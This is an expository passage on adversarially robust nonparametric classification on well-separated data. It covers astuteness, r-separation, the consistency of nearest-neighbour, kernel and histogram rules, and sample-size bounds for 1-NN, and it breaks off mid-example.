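# Adversarially robust nonparametric classification on well-separated data

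## Separated classes, robust accuracy and local classifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as a digit to a scan of handwriting. Adversarially robust classification is the area of machine learning concerned with keeping those labels correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. Most research in this area is on neural networks, but some is on nonparametric classifiers, which have no fixed number of parameters and predict from the training points near the input. The simplest of these, the nearest-neighbour rule, copies the label of the closest training point.

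These nonparametric classifiers use distances or small regions of space, and the adversary's changes are also limited by distance, so much of the theory is geometric. It starts from the fact that if the classes are far enough apart, some classifier labels every example correctly, even after any permitted alteration. The proof takes only a few lines, but finding such a classifier from data is harder.

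### Perturbations and astuteness

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) considers an adversary who knows the classifier and all its training data but cannot interfere with training and attacks only afterwards. Its example is a slightly defaced stop sign that an autonomous car mistakes for a yield sign.

To measure "slight" one needs a metric dist(x, x′) on inputs. Wang and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance; work on images often uses the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change in any single coordinate. The perturbation radius ε is the largest distance by which the adversary may move an input. An adversarial example for a classifier f at an input x is another input x′, within that distance, with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The robustness radius of f at x is the distance to the nearest point that f labels differently:

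ρ(f, x) = inf { dist(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

The true label does not appear in this formula. A classifier that outputs "stop" for every input has no adversarial examples, but it is useless. Wang and colleagues also observe that only a constant classifier can have a robustness radius of at least ε at every point of the space, because any decision boundary has points right next to it. They therefore consider only inputs that the data distribution produces, and they also require correctness. The astuteness of f at radius ε, also called robust accuracy, is the probability that a fresh example (x, y) satisfies f(x′) = y for every x′ with dist(x, x′) ≤ ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy, and it never increases as ε grows. Computing it exactly for neural networks is NP-hard in general, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), so experimenters usually rely on bounds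 or the results of particular attacks.

The Bayes classifier is the most accurate classifier on a given distribution, so it is the standard for ordinary accuracy. With two labels, +1 and −1, let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has label +1. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. When the classes do not overlap, η is 0 or 1 wherever there are data, and the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes. But Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, stress that it is undefined outside the support of the distribution (the region where data occur), and an adversary's inputs often land there.

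A case on a line, with intervals from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, makes the difference visible. The positive examples are spread evenly over [0, 0.25) and the negative ones over (0.5, 1]. Each class makes up half of the data, and ε = 0.1. Nothing ever falls between 0.25 and 0.5. Compare two classifiers, both of which predict +1 to the left of a boundary and −1 to the right of it:

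- With the boundary at 0.375, the adversary can push a positive example no further than 0.35 and a negative one no lower than 0.4. Nothing crosses, and astuteness is 1.
- With the boundary at 0.25, every positive example above 0.15 can cross. That is 0.1/0.25 = 40% of the positives and 20% of all examples, so astuteness is 0.8.

Both classifiers have accuracy 1, and both are Bayes classifiers. Ordinary testing can't distinguish them, because they disagree only in the gap. Any boundary from 0.35 to 0.4 would work as well as 0.375.

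### Four local rules

So we ask how a nonparametric rule labels the empty space between the classes. Let the training set be (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each yᵢ is +1 or −1.

**k-nearest neighbours (k-NN)** takes a vote among the k training points closest to x. For k = 1, the space divides into n Voronoi cells, each containing the inputs closer to one training point than to any other. Under Euclidean distance, the boundary between two neighbouring cells lies halfway between their training points, so each cell is a convex polyhedron defined by at most n − 1 linear inequalities. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses this to search the cells one by one for the closest adversarial example. For larger k, there can be one region for every set of k training points, and the number of regions grows roughly like nᵏ.

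**Kernel rules** classify a point x by a weighted vote over all the training points. The weight of xᵢ is proportional to K(dist(x, xᵢ)/h), where K is a decreasing function such as the Gaussian K(t) = exp(−t²), and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a Gaussian and a small h, the closest few points have nearly all the weight.

**Histograms** divide the space into boxes and label each box by a majority vote of the points inside it. The version that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyse starts with a single cube around the data and splits every cube that holds more than kₙ points into 2ᵈ equal cubes, until no such cubes remain. Here d is the dimension and kₙ is a threshold that grows with the sample size. Empty cubes get the label −1 by default, regardless of which class is closer.

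**Decision trees** test one feature at a time (for example, whether the third coordinate is below 0.7) until they reach a leaf, which has a label. Each leaf is again a box, possibly unbounded on some sides. A tree with L leaves and depth D divides the space into L convex regions, each described by at most D inequalities.

The first three fit a common form, the weight function. A weight function computes weights w₁(x), …, wₙ(x), which are nonnegative and add up to 1, and then predicts

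+1 if w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The weights may depend on the positions of the training points but not on their labels. In k-NN the k nearest points get 1/k each and the others get 0. In a kernel rule each point gets its kernel value divided by the sum of all the kernel values. In a histogram the m points in the same cell as x get 1/m each. (An empty cell has no points to weigh, which is why the histogram needs its default.)

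Most decision trees are not weight functions. The usual training procedure uses the labels to choose thresholds, so changing one label can move the boundaries of the boxes and change the weights. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) count only "certain kinds of decision trees" as weight functions, so a theorem about weight functions does not automatically apply to an ordinary decision tree.

### The factor of two

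A distribution is r-separated if any two points of different classes are more than 2r apart. If an adversary can move an input by up to ε, the classes must be more than 2ε apart, not just ε, because the classifier has to withstand attacks on both classes. If a positive point and a negative point are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of each, and any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them.

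The intervals on the line show this if ε rises to 0.15. The gap of 0.25 is still wider than ε, but the adversary can move a positive example at 0.24 and a negative one at 0.51 to the same point, 0.375, where no classifier can label both correctly. The best attainable astuteness drops from 1 to 0.95. A boundary at 0.4 achieves this but leaves the negatives between 0.5 and 0.55 vulnerable. To protect every example against ε = 0.15, the gap would have to be about 0.3.

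*The Cost of Robustness* (2025), which studies neural networks that memorise a finite dataset, defines the separation constant as half the smallest distance between two differently labelled points. Balls of any larger radius around the closest two such points intersect.

Papers differ on whether classes exactly 2r apart count as separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) requires a distance of "at least 2r". Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri write "at least" in the introduction of their 2020 paper and "more than" in the formal definition. The 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues requires at least 2r in its text, but its procedure for cleaning a training set also breaks up pairs at exactly 2r. The difference matters only if the adversary may move points by the full radius r, because two points exactly 2r apart can then meet in the middle. A distance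 of at least 2r is enough if the adversary must move points by less than r, and a distance of more than 2r is enough in either case.

The older paper by Wang and colleagues differs more, because it defines "r-separated" to mean that differently labelled points are more than r apart, with no factor of two. A set that is 0.2-separated by that definition is only 0.1-separated by the later one.

Separation also depends on the metric. As the 2019 paper points out, any two different inputs made of zeros and ones are at ℓ∞ distance 1. For such inputs, the ℓ∞ distance therefore gives no information about which points are similar.

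### Why separated classes admit a robust classifier

Let X⁺ be the set of all possible positive inputs and X⁻ the set of all possible negative ones, and suppose they are r-separated. Then there is a classifier with astuteness 1. It labels every point within distance r of a point in X⁺ as +1, every point within distance r of a point in X⁻ as −1, and the rest of the space arbitrarily. No point gets two labels, because that would require a positive and a negative input within 2r of each other, which contradicts r-separation.

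Yang and colleagues prove the result with an explicit formula, which says more about what such a classifier looks like. Write dist(x, A) for the distance from x to the closest point of a set A, and let

f(x) = ( dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺) ) / 2r.

The classifier predicts the sign of f(x), which is the label of the class whose region is closer to x. The proof that it has astuteness 1 at radius r has three steps.

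1. *f changes slowly.* If x moves to x′, its distance to a fixed set changes by at most dist(x, x′), by the triangle inequality. The numerator of f is a difference of two such distances, so it changes by at most 2·dist(x, x′), and f itself by at most dist(x, x′)/r. In the usual terminology, f is Lipschitz with constant 1/r.
2. *f is large on the data.* At a positive input x, dist(x, X⁺) = 0 and dist(x, X⁻) > 2r, so f(x) > 1. At a negative input, for the same reason, f(x) < −1.
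3. *The sign survives the attack.* Take a positive x and any x′ with dist(x, x′) ≤ r. By the first step f drops by at most 1 on the way from x to x′, and it started above 1. So f(x′) > 0 and the label is still +1. Negative inputs work the same way.

If the classes are exactly 2r apart, the second step gives only f(x) ≥ 1 and the third only f(x′) ≥ 0. A value of 0 is a tie, and no tie-breaking rule is correct for both classes. (The second step also assumes, as Yang and colleagues do, that some point of the other class attains the smallest distance.) Their argument for more than two classes is nearly identical, with a classifier that computes the distance to each class and picks the nearest one.

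The link between Lipschitz functions and margins predates work on adversarial examples. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) classifies points in general metric spaces with Lipschitz functions and interprets the inverse of the Lipschitz constant as a margin. Here that inverse is r, the perturbation radius the classifier withstands. The paper also shows that 1-NN is a special case of its classifier.

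In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri derived much the same classifier from the Bayes classifier. They extended it beyond the support by giving each outside point the label of the nearest region, which on separated classes is the sign of f. They also criticized astuteness for imposing one radius on all inputs, which may be too large where the classes are close and needlessly small where they are far apart. The distance rule avoids this problem because its boundary runs midway between the classes however wide the gap is.

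The theorem does not provide a way to obtain the classifier from a finite sample, because computing f(x) requires X⁺ and X⁻, which together contain every input that could occur. The obvious substitute is the distance to the nearest *training* point of each class, which turns the rule into 1-NN. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) makes this substitution inside a neural network. It shows that, for any r-separated dataset of n points, a two-layer network of a special type, with a number of hidden units proportional to n, can represent the nearest-neighbour rule. The network is provably robust on all n points, but these are the same points used to build it. Yang and colleagues note that their classifier and 1-NN differ on any finite sample and coincide only in the limit of infinite data or when the supports are known.

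The line example shows how much this can reduce astuteness. Suppose the rightmost positive example in a small training set is at 0.10 and the leftmost negative one is at 0.52. The 1-NN boundary is then at 0.31, inside the gap, so accuracy is still perfect. Every training point is more than 0.2 from the boundary, twice what ε = 0.1 requires. But the adversary can move new positive examples between 0.21 and 0.25 across the boundary, so astuteness is 0.92. More training data would probably fix this by filling in the ends of the intervals and moving the boundary towards 0.375.

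Yang and colleagues found that several image datasets are separated, apart from a few bad examples. But this finding covers only the images collected, while the theorem requires separation for all the images the distribution could produce. Even when the distribution is separated, a given rule may not be r-consistent, meaning that its astuteness may not approach the best possible as its training set grows.

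## Limit theorems: which rules become robust as data grow

A learning rule is consistent if, for any distribution, its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the training set grows. Nearest neighbours, kernel rules and histograms are consistent under mild conditions. But a consistent rule can put its boundary anywhere in the gap between separated classes, so robustness requires its own definition and theorems.

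### r-consistency

Wang and colleagues use the standard that a rule should become robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) give an example where this standard is very weak. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the probability of the label +1 oscillates around 1/2 with a period of r/2. Every input has others within distance r that the Bayes classifier labels differently, so the Bayes classifier's astuteness at radius r is 0. A classifier that always predicts +1 has astuteness of about 1/2, because it is right half the time and no perturbation changes its prediction.

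They therefore compare a rule with the r-optimal classifier, the one with the highest astuteness at radius r. Write A_r(f) for the astuteness of f at radius r, and A*_r for the highest astuteness that any classifier has there. A rule is r-consistent if for every distribution, every tolerance τ and δ between 0 and 1, and every slack γ between 0 and r, there is a sample size N with the following property. For all n ≥ N, the classifier fₙ that the rule learns from n examples satisfies

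A_{r−γ}(fₙ) ≥ A*_r − τ

with probability at least 1 − δ. On an r-separated distribution A*_r is 1, so the rule has to become correct and robust on almost every example.

The left side uses the slightly smaller radius r − γ because a finite sample rarely determines the boundary exactly. For example, in 1-NN, let x be a positive input whose nearest positive training point is at distance s. If the adversary moves x by t, it ends up at most t + s from that training point and more than 2r − t from every negative one. The nearest neighbour must then be positive if t + s ≤ 2r − t, or equivalently t ≤ r − s/2. More data make s smaller, but for most inputs it never reaches zero, so the guaranteed radius stays slightly below r.

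### A condition on faraway training points

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that a weight function is r-consistent on every r-separated distribution if it satisfies one condition. For every pair of distances 0 < a < b,

E [ sup { W_b(x′) : dist(X, x′) ≤ a } ] → 0 as n → ∞,

where W_b(x′) is the total weight that the rule gives, when it classifies x′, to training points more than b away from x′. The expectation is over a fresh input X and the training set.

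The supremum represents the adversary, who sees the training set and picks the worst x′ within distance a of X. The condition requires that almost all the weight at this x′ still go to training points within distance b of it. It must allow b > a, because x′ may lie in empty space where the closest data are about a away.

The model for this theorem is one that the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 about ordinary accuracy. Stone's theorem has three conditions on the weights:

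1. There is a constant c such that E[Σ wᵢ(X) g(xᵢ)] ≤ c·E[g(X)] for every nonnegative function g with a finite mean. This stops a rule from systematically giving too much weight to some small region.
2. For every a > 0, the expected weight on training points more than a away from X tends to 0.
3. The expected value of the largest single weight tends to 0, so that no one label decides the vote.

The robust theorem drops the first and third conditions. The third is there to average out wrong labels, which r-separated classes don't have. According to Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, the second condition alone gives ordinary consistency on such data. For robustness, they strengthen it so that the far weight must vanish everywhere in a ball around a typical input, not just at the input itself as in Stone's theorem.

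The hard part of the proof is getting from an average over inputs to a statement about every point the adversary can reach. The proof assumes that finitely many balls of any given size cover the input space, as they do in a bounded region of ordinary space. Given a small γ, finitely many balls of radius γ, each with positive probability, then cover all but a fraction τ of the data. We write α for the smallest of these probabilities.

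Suppose there is a bad place x*, meaning a point within r − 3γ of one of the balls where training points more than r away have at least a third of the weight. Every input in that ball is within 2γ + (r − 3γ) = r − γ of x*, so an adversary with radius r − γ can move any of them there. A fresh input falls in the ball with probability at least α. If a fraction p of training sets have a bad place, the expectation in the theorem (with a = r − γ and b = r) is therefore at least αp/3. The condition makes this expectation tend to 0, and α does not depend on n, so p also tends to 0.

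For large n, there are thus almost certainly no bad places. Each ball is too small to contain both classes. If a ball contains positive inputs, the negative training points are more than 2r − 2γ from everything in it, and hence more than r + γ from any place within r − 3γ of it. They have less than a third of the weight at any such place, so the classifier predicts positive there. The classifier is therefore correct and robust at radius r − 3γ on all the balls, which contain at least a fraction 1 − τ of the data.

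### Nearest neighbours and fast-decaying kernels

For k-NN the condition holds whenever k/n tends to 0. The proof uses the same kind of cover, with γ small enough that a + 2γ < b. For large n, each ball very probably contains at least αn/2 training points, which is more than k because k/n tends to 0. If x is in a ball and the adversary moves it by at most a, all the training points in that ball are within a + 2γ of the new position. So the k nearest neighbours are all closer than b, and the far weight is exactly zero.

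This includes k = 1, so on separated data the 1-nearest-neighbour rule becomes robust without any defence, whereas Stone's theorem requires k to tend to infinity. The requirement that k/n tend to 0 still matters. Suppose 10% of the examples are at −1 with label −1, the other 90% are at 1 with label +1, and k is always 30% of the sample. The neighbours of an input at −1 then include all the negative examples and about twice as many positive ones, so k-NN misclassifies it however much data there are.

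For kernel rules, the theorem of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri requires that the bandwidth h tend to 0 and that the kernel K satisfy K(ct)/K(t) → 0 as t grows, for every c > 1. With the Gaussian kernel, a training point at distance 0.15 from the attacked input has exp(−(0.15² − 0.1²)/h²) times the weight of one at distance 0.1. This ratio is 0.0067 at h = 0.05 and less than one part in ten trillion at h = 0.02. A fixed fraction of the training points are near the input, so even if all the others are far, their combined weight becomes negligible relative to that of the near points.

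Kernels that fall off like a power of the distance don't have this property. With K(t) = 1/(1 + t), the ratio for the same two points approaches 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, as h shrinks. Because the bandwidth cancels out in the limit, a large class far away can outvote a small one nearby.

### Two rules that fail on separated classes

The histogram fails on the two intervals from the earlier example, [0, 0.25) and (0.5, 1]. Suppose the first cell is [0, 1]. The rule cuts it at 0.5 and then cuts the left half at 0.25. The cell [0.25, 0.5) never contains a training point, however large the sample, so it is never split and keeps the default label −1. The boundary therefore settles at 0.25, the edge of the positive class. As we saw, this boundary has accuracy 1 but astuteness of only 0.8 at ε = 0.1.

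Giving an empty cell the majority label of the larger cell it was cut from would help somewhat. The cell [0.25, 0.5) would become positive and the boundary would move to 0.5, but the negatives between 0.5 and 0.6 would then be exposed instead, for an astuteness of 0.9. The grid determines where the cuts fall, and in this case neither is in the middle of the gap.

The second counterexample reuses the point masses at −1 and 1, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the kernel K(t) = exp(−min(t, 0.2)²), which stops decaying at t = 0.2. Let ε = 0.3, so the adversary can move a negative example from −1 to −0.7, at distances 0.3 and 1.7 from the training points. Once the bandwidth is below 1, both distances are in the flat part of the kernel, and every training point has the same weight. About 0.9 of the total weight is then positive, so the classifier mislabels the moved example. Astuteness is therefore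 at most 0.9, although the classes are far enough apart for it to be 1.

This rule is not consistent, contrary to what Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri say, so it is not an example of accuracy without robustness. The kernel never falls below exp(−0.04), or about 0.96, so even at −1 the negatives have a relative weight of 0.1 and the positives about 0.86. The rule therefore mislabels the small class even with no adversary present, and its accuracy is also 0.9.

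With the kernel 1/(1 + t), both classes are eventually labelled correctly as the bandwidth shrinks, because at −1 the positives' weight vanishes relative to the negatives'. At −0.7, however, the relative weights approach 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for the negatives and 0.9/1.7 = 0.53 for the positives, so the point is labelled positive. The limiting boundary is at −0.8, only 0.2 from the small class and 1.8 from the large one. With a Gaussian kernel and h = 0.1, it would be at about −0.005, near the middle. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open which kernels are r-consistent, since their condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

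### Noisy labels and the size of k

The results so far assume noiseless labels, but when labels are noisy, the choice of k matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed k, the robustness radius of k-NN at an input x tends to 0 in probability if the inputs have a density, η is continuous near x, and η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. This happens because, as the sample grows, the adversary is more likely to find a point close to x where k-NN predicts a different label.

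Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and k = 3. At any given place, the probability that at least two of the three nearest labels are wrong is 0.028. But as the sample grows, there are more places arbitrarily close to x whose sets of three neighbours do not overlap. Among 200 such places, the chance that at least one has a wrong majority is above 99%.

Label noise reduces the accuracy of 1-NN far less than its astuteness. The paper cites Cover and Hart's 1967 result that 1-NN has a limiting accuracy of 1 − 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the Bayes classifier. With 10% noise everywhere, this accuracy is 0.82, while astuteness goes to 0 at every positive radius. Where the labels are noise-free, however, k-NN with constant k does become robust. Wang and colleagues prove this for inputs whose surroundings contain only one label, which agrees with the later result for separated classes.

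The other regime they analyse is very large k. Let Δₙ be a margin that tends to 0 as n grows. Their theorem requires k to be at least a constant times

√(dn log n) / Δₙ,

where d is the dimension, so k must grow slightly faster than √(dn log n), which is how their summary puts it. It must also remain a vanishing fraction of n for the neighbourhoods to shrink. With k this large, the average label in *every* ball containing k training points is very probably close to its expected value. k-NN then agrees with the Bayes classifier at all the places the adversary can reach, except where η is within about Δₙ of 1/2. Its robust region approaches that of the Bayes classifier.

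For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, √(dn log n) is about 22,700 neighbours, more than a third of the training set, even before dividing by Δₙ. Wang and colleagues call such values too high to use in practice. They did not know whether k had to be this large, or what happens between constant k and their threshold. A 2021 paper with a different aim provided most of the answer.

### One radius for every input?

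That paper, by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, aimed to do without a fixed perturbation radius. Their objection to a fixed radius becomes clear if we add a cluster of positive examples at 1.1 to the two intervals on the line. The cluster is 0.1 from the nearest negatives, while the gap between the two intervals is 0.25 wide. If we require robustness at radius 0.1, no classifier can protect both the new cluster and the negatives above 0.9. If we lower the radius to 0.04, a classifier can protect everything, but a boundary at 0.3 then counts as perfect in the wider gap, even though one at 0.375 would withstand attacks three times as large as that radius.

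Their alternative is the extension of the Bayes classifier described earlier, which labels points outside the data by the nearest region. They call it the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier, or neighborhood optimal classifier for short. What is new is the way they measure its robustness. Each input x has its own region V_x, which contains every x′ that is closer to x than to any input where the Bayes classifier is undecided or prefers the other label. If that other side is at distance D from x, then V_x contains every point less than D/2 away. On the original two intervals, the input 0 is protected up to 0.25 and the input 0.2 up to 0.35. (Inputs where η is exactly 1/2 get no protection, since either label is as good as the other.)

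The classifier's astuteness over these regions equals the Bayes classifier's accuracy, so this robustness does not reduce accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also state that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input. Taken literally, this is false on the line. The region of the input 0 stops at 0.25, but the classifier's boundary is at 0.375, so one could enlarge the region of every positive input up to that boundary, and likewise for negative inputs. A weaker statement holds for separated classes. Together, the regions fill the whole space except the boundary, so any equally accurate classifier that is robust on all of them must agree with the neighborhood optimal one off the boundary.

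The definition of convergence uses slightly smaller regions. For κ between 0 and 1, the smaller region contains the points x′ whose distance from x is less than κ times their distance from the other side. At κ = 1/2, this protects x up to a distance of D/3. A rule is neighborhood consistent if, for every distribution and every κ < 1, its astuteness over these regions approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. κ has the same role as the slack γ, but the amount of shrinkage scales with the distance between the classes.

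Since this must hold for noisy distributions too, k = 1 no longer works. For k-NN, it is sufficient that k/n tends to 0 and k/log n tends to infinity. The logarithm comes from counting the subsets of training points that can vote. Under Euclidean distance, the points that vote at any location the adversary might choose are those inside some ball. There are infinitely many locations, but balls can select only on the order of n^(d+2) different subsets. The chance that a given subset votes incorrectly falls exponentially in k, so once k is large compared with log n, none of them is likely to do so.

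With k of order log n or smaller, k-NN can fail to be robust. In Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's example, inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x. Near 0.4 the Bayes label is −1, but 40% of the labels are +1. If k = 10 log n, a given group of k neighbours has a positive majority with probability roughly n^(−0.2). The number of non-overlapping groups near 0.4 grows like n/log n, so some of them will almost certainly have a positive majority. k-NN is then not robust at any nearby input that an adversary can move to one of these groups. A larger multiple of log n doesn't solve the problem, because the same thing happens closer to 1/2. Accuracy still converges as long as k tends to infinity, however slowly.

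These results fill most of the gap that Wang and colleagues left, although for a somewhat different notion of robustness. For k-nearest neighbors to converge to the robustness of the best ordinary classifier, k has to grow faster than log n, which is far less than √n (about 11 versus 245 at n = 60,000).

For kernels, noise limits how fast the bandwidth may shrink. On separated data, any rate works. With noise, the kernel must be decreasing and integrable and must satisfy the earlier decay condition. In addition, nh^d must tend to infinity, and so must (n/log n)·K(t/h) for every t. For a Gaussian kernel, the condition on K(t/h) means that h must shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n), which is 0.27 at a million examples and still 0.19 at a trillion. If h shrank faster, the nearest point would have almost all the weight at some places, and the kernel rule would behave like 1-NN. Histograms fail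 again because their empty cells still have arbitrary labels.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on synthetic data made of circles of different sizes, with 20% of the labels flipped, so the best possible accuracy is 0.8. They searched a grid of points in each region for adversarial examples, with κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponential kernel, which meets the conditions, astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values of κ, though more slowly for larger ones. With a polynomial kernel, accuracy appeared to converge but astuteness did not, and the results worsened as κ increased. Each measurement averages three trials of only 20 test points, so the experiment checks little more than the direction of the theory.

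The neighborhood optimal classifier never sacrifices accuracy for robustness, which is an advantage only for some distributions. When the most likely label alternates with a period of r/2, the classifier is identical to the Bayes classifier, and every input is within r/8 of a change of label. Someone who must withstand attacks of size r would be better off with a constant classifier. For that purpose, r-consistency remains the right target, and it is attainable even when classes overlap if adversarial pruning is first used to remove training points. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether another formulation would balance accuracy and robustness better.

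### Unknown sample sizes

The consistency theorems of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that some N exists but do not give its size, which can differ for every distribution. In the k-NN proof, the size is unknown because it depends on α, the probability of the least likely ball in the cover, which is known only to be positive. The proof needs each ball to contain more than k training points, which it gets from the inequality αn/2 > k. If α were one in a million, the proof would not cover 1-NN until the training set had more than two million examples. Wang and colleagues give an explicit threshold on n for constant k and noise-free labels, but it also contains an unknown probability, that of the single-label balls around the points the adversary can reach.

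The consistency theorems don't give a value for N, so they can't rank the rules that pass. On separated data, 1-NN and k-NN with k = √n both reach astuteness 1 in the limit, but either could be ahead at n = 1,000. A histogram could beat both on a small sample, even though its astuteness later stays at 0.8. To calculate N, we need to know how many small balls it takes to cover the data and how much probability each ball has.

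## Upper bounds: how many samples are enough

For 1-NN on separated classes, a short calculation gives a sample size that guarantees high astuteness. This size depends on how many small cells it takes to cover the data, but not on how probable each cell is, so it does not involve the unknown probability α that kept the limit theorems from giving a number.

### When one training point protects an input

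Suppose the classes are r-separated, and a fresh input x has a training point of its own class within distance ρ. The adversary moves x to x′, at most ε away. As in the discussion of r-consistency, x′ is then within ρ + ε of that training point and more than 2r − ε from the other class, so 1-NN still gives the correct label if

ρ ≤ 2(r − ε).

If the classes may be exactly 2r apart, the inequality has to be strict. With r = 0.1, a training point within 0.1 of x is close enough when ε = 0.05, but it has to be within 0.02 when ε = 0.09. Other training points can't remove this protection, because those of the other class are always too far away.

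### From cells to a sample size

Let the inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ with the ℓ∞ distance. Cut each axis into ⌈1/(2(r − ε))⌉ equal pieces, which divides the cube into

N = ⌈1/(2(r − ε))⌉ᵈ

cells. Two inputs in the same cell are at most 2(r − ε) apart, so they belong to the same class and either one would protect the other. 1-NN can therefore fail only on fresh inputs that land in a cell with no training point.

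Write p_B for the probability of cell B. All n training points miss it with probability (1 − p_B)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−np_B). The expected probability that a fresh input lands in an empty cell is then

Σ p_B(1 − p_B)ⁿ ≤ (1/n) Σ np_B exp(−np_B) ≤ N/(en),

because t·exp(−t) is never larger than 1/e. An improbable cell is often empty, but fresh inputs rarely land there. A probable cell is almost never empty. The worst cells are those with probability 1/n, and even they contribute only 1/(en) each. With n = 37N the total is 1/(37e), just under 1%, so astuteness is at least 99% on average.

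The average is over training sets, and a particular training set can do worse. By Markov's inequality, at most one in ten has astuteness below 90%. The definition of r-consistency requires more, namely astuteness of at least 1 − τ with probability at least 1 − δ, and for this

n ≥ (N/τ) ln(N/δ)

is enough. The cells with probability below τ/N add up to less than τ, so they can be ignored. Each of the others stays empty with probability at most exp(−nτ/N) ≤ δ/N, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of them does.

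Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert use the cell argument in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They assume that some classifier is robust at radius δ on the whole distribution, which forces differently labelled inputs to be at least 2δ apart. They then prove that 1-NN has an average astuteness of at least 99% at radius δ/2 once

n ≥ 37⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ.

This is the formula above with r = δ and ε = δ/2, which makes the cells δ wide. Prach and Lampert remark that the proof adapts to any radius below δ.

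### How fast the count grows

The table shows 37N for r = 0.1. The last column is for Euclidean distance.

| Dimension | ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.09 | Euclidean, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,700 | 92,500 | 8,325 |
| 5 | 3.7 million | 12 billion | 240 million |
| 10 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |

Each extra dimension multiplies the count by 10 in the first column and by 50 in the second. The count grows without limit as ε approaches r, because the cells are 2(r − ε) wide and halving r − ε multiplies their number by about 2ᵈ. At ε = r, only a training point identical to x would be certain to protect x. This is why r-consistency allows the slack γ, which here equals r − ε.

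For Euclidean perturbations, Prach and Lampert state without proof that many more points may be necessary, on the order of cᵈ·d^(d/2) for some constant c. The extra factor arises because a cube's diagonal is √d times as long as its side. To keep any two points of a cell within 2(r − ε), the side has to shrink by a factor of √d, which increases the number of cells by a factor of about d^(d/2). A more efficient shape than a cube would not help much, because no set of diameter 0.1 has more volume than a ball of radius 0.05. In 10 dimensions, at least 4 × 10¹² cells are therefore necessary, compared with 10¹⁰ for ℓ∞. Euclidean separation is also the weaker assumption, since two inputs at Euclidean distance 0.2 can be much closer in every coordinate.

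These counts are all sufficient, but often far larger than necessary. If the data are spread evenly over the N cells, about 4.6N points leave only 1% of the probability in empty cells. The difference is larger for the two intervals on the line, [0, 0.25) and (0.5, 1]. Here r = 0.125, and for ε = 0.1 the cells are 0.05 wide, which gives 20 cells and a bound of 740 points. Yet about 20 points bring the average astuteness above 99%. The 1-NN boundary depends only on the training point nearest the gap on each side, and it is in the wrong place only if the two points' distances from the edges of the gap differ by more than 0.05. Most of the 740 points are needed only to fill cells that don't affect the boundary. For some distributions, however, every learning rule needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

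### Data that fill little of the space

The derivation also works when the data fill only part of the cube. We can cover the support with N balls of radius r − ε and assign each point to the first ball that contains it. Any two points assigned to the same ball are at most 2(r − ε) apart, so the rest of the argument holds in any metric, with the covering number of the support replacing that of the cube. If images of 784 pixels all lay on a unit square parallel to two of the axes, the bound for r = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞ would be 3,700 samples, as in two dimensions, instead of 37 × 10⁷⁸⁴. 1-NN would benefit even without being given the square's location. The covering number of natural images is unknown, though, and a rough estimate by Prach and Lampert for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, still gives a sample size far too large to be practical.

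### A coarser cover than ball-based training needs

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a k-dimensional manifold (a curve or curved surface) in d-dimensional space. They measure separation by the reach, the shortest distance from the data to a point equidistant from two classes. The reach is half the smallest distance between classes, so it corresponds to r. They prove that if every point of the manifolds has a training point of its own class within 2(r − ε), then 1-NN correctly labels everything within ε of the data.

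This is the same covering condition applied to all possible inputs, so astuteness is 1 rather than 99%. The theorem assumes that the training set already forms such a cover and does not give the number of random examples needed to obtain one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also allow training points to lie up to τ off the manifold, which reduces the permitted distance to 2(r − ε) − τ.

They compare 1-NN with a model of adversarial training, in which a neural network trains on perturbed copies of its examples. The model is a learner that is correct within distance r of every training point and may do anything elsewhere. An attacked input can be as far as ρ + ε from the nearest training point, so this learner is guaranteed to be correct only if ρ + ε ≤ r, or ρ ≤ r − ε. The guarantee for 1-NN allows ρ to be twice as large, and halving the spacing of a cover in k dimensions takes about 2ᵏ times as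 many points.

The exact requirements can be worked out for one example, in which the classes are two parallel flat plates of dimension k at distance 2, so r = 1. Let ρ be the largest distance from a point on a plate to the nearest training point on the same plate. The worst attack moves a point at this distance by ε straight towards the other plate. The point is then √(ε² + ρ²) from the nearest training point of its own class and may be only 2 − ε from one of the other class.

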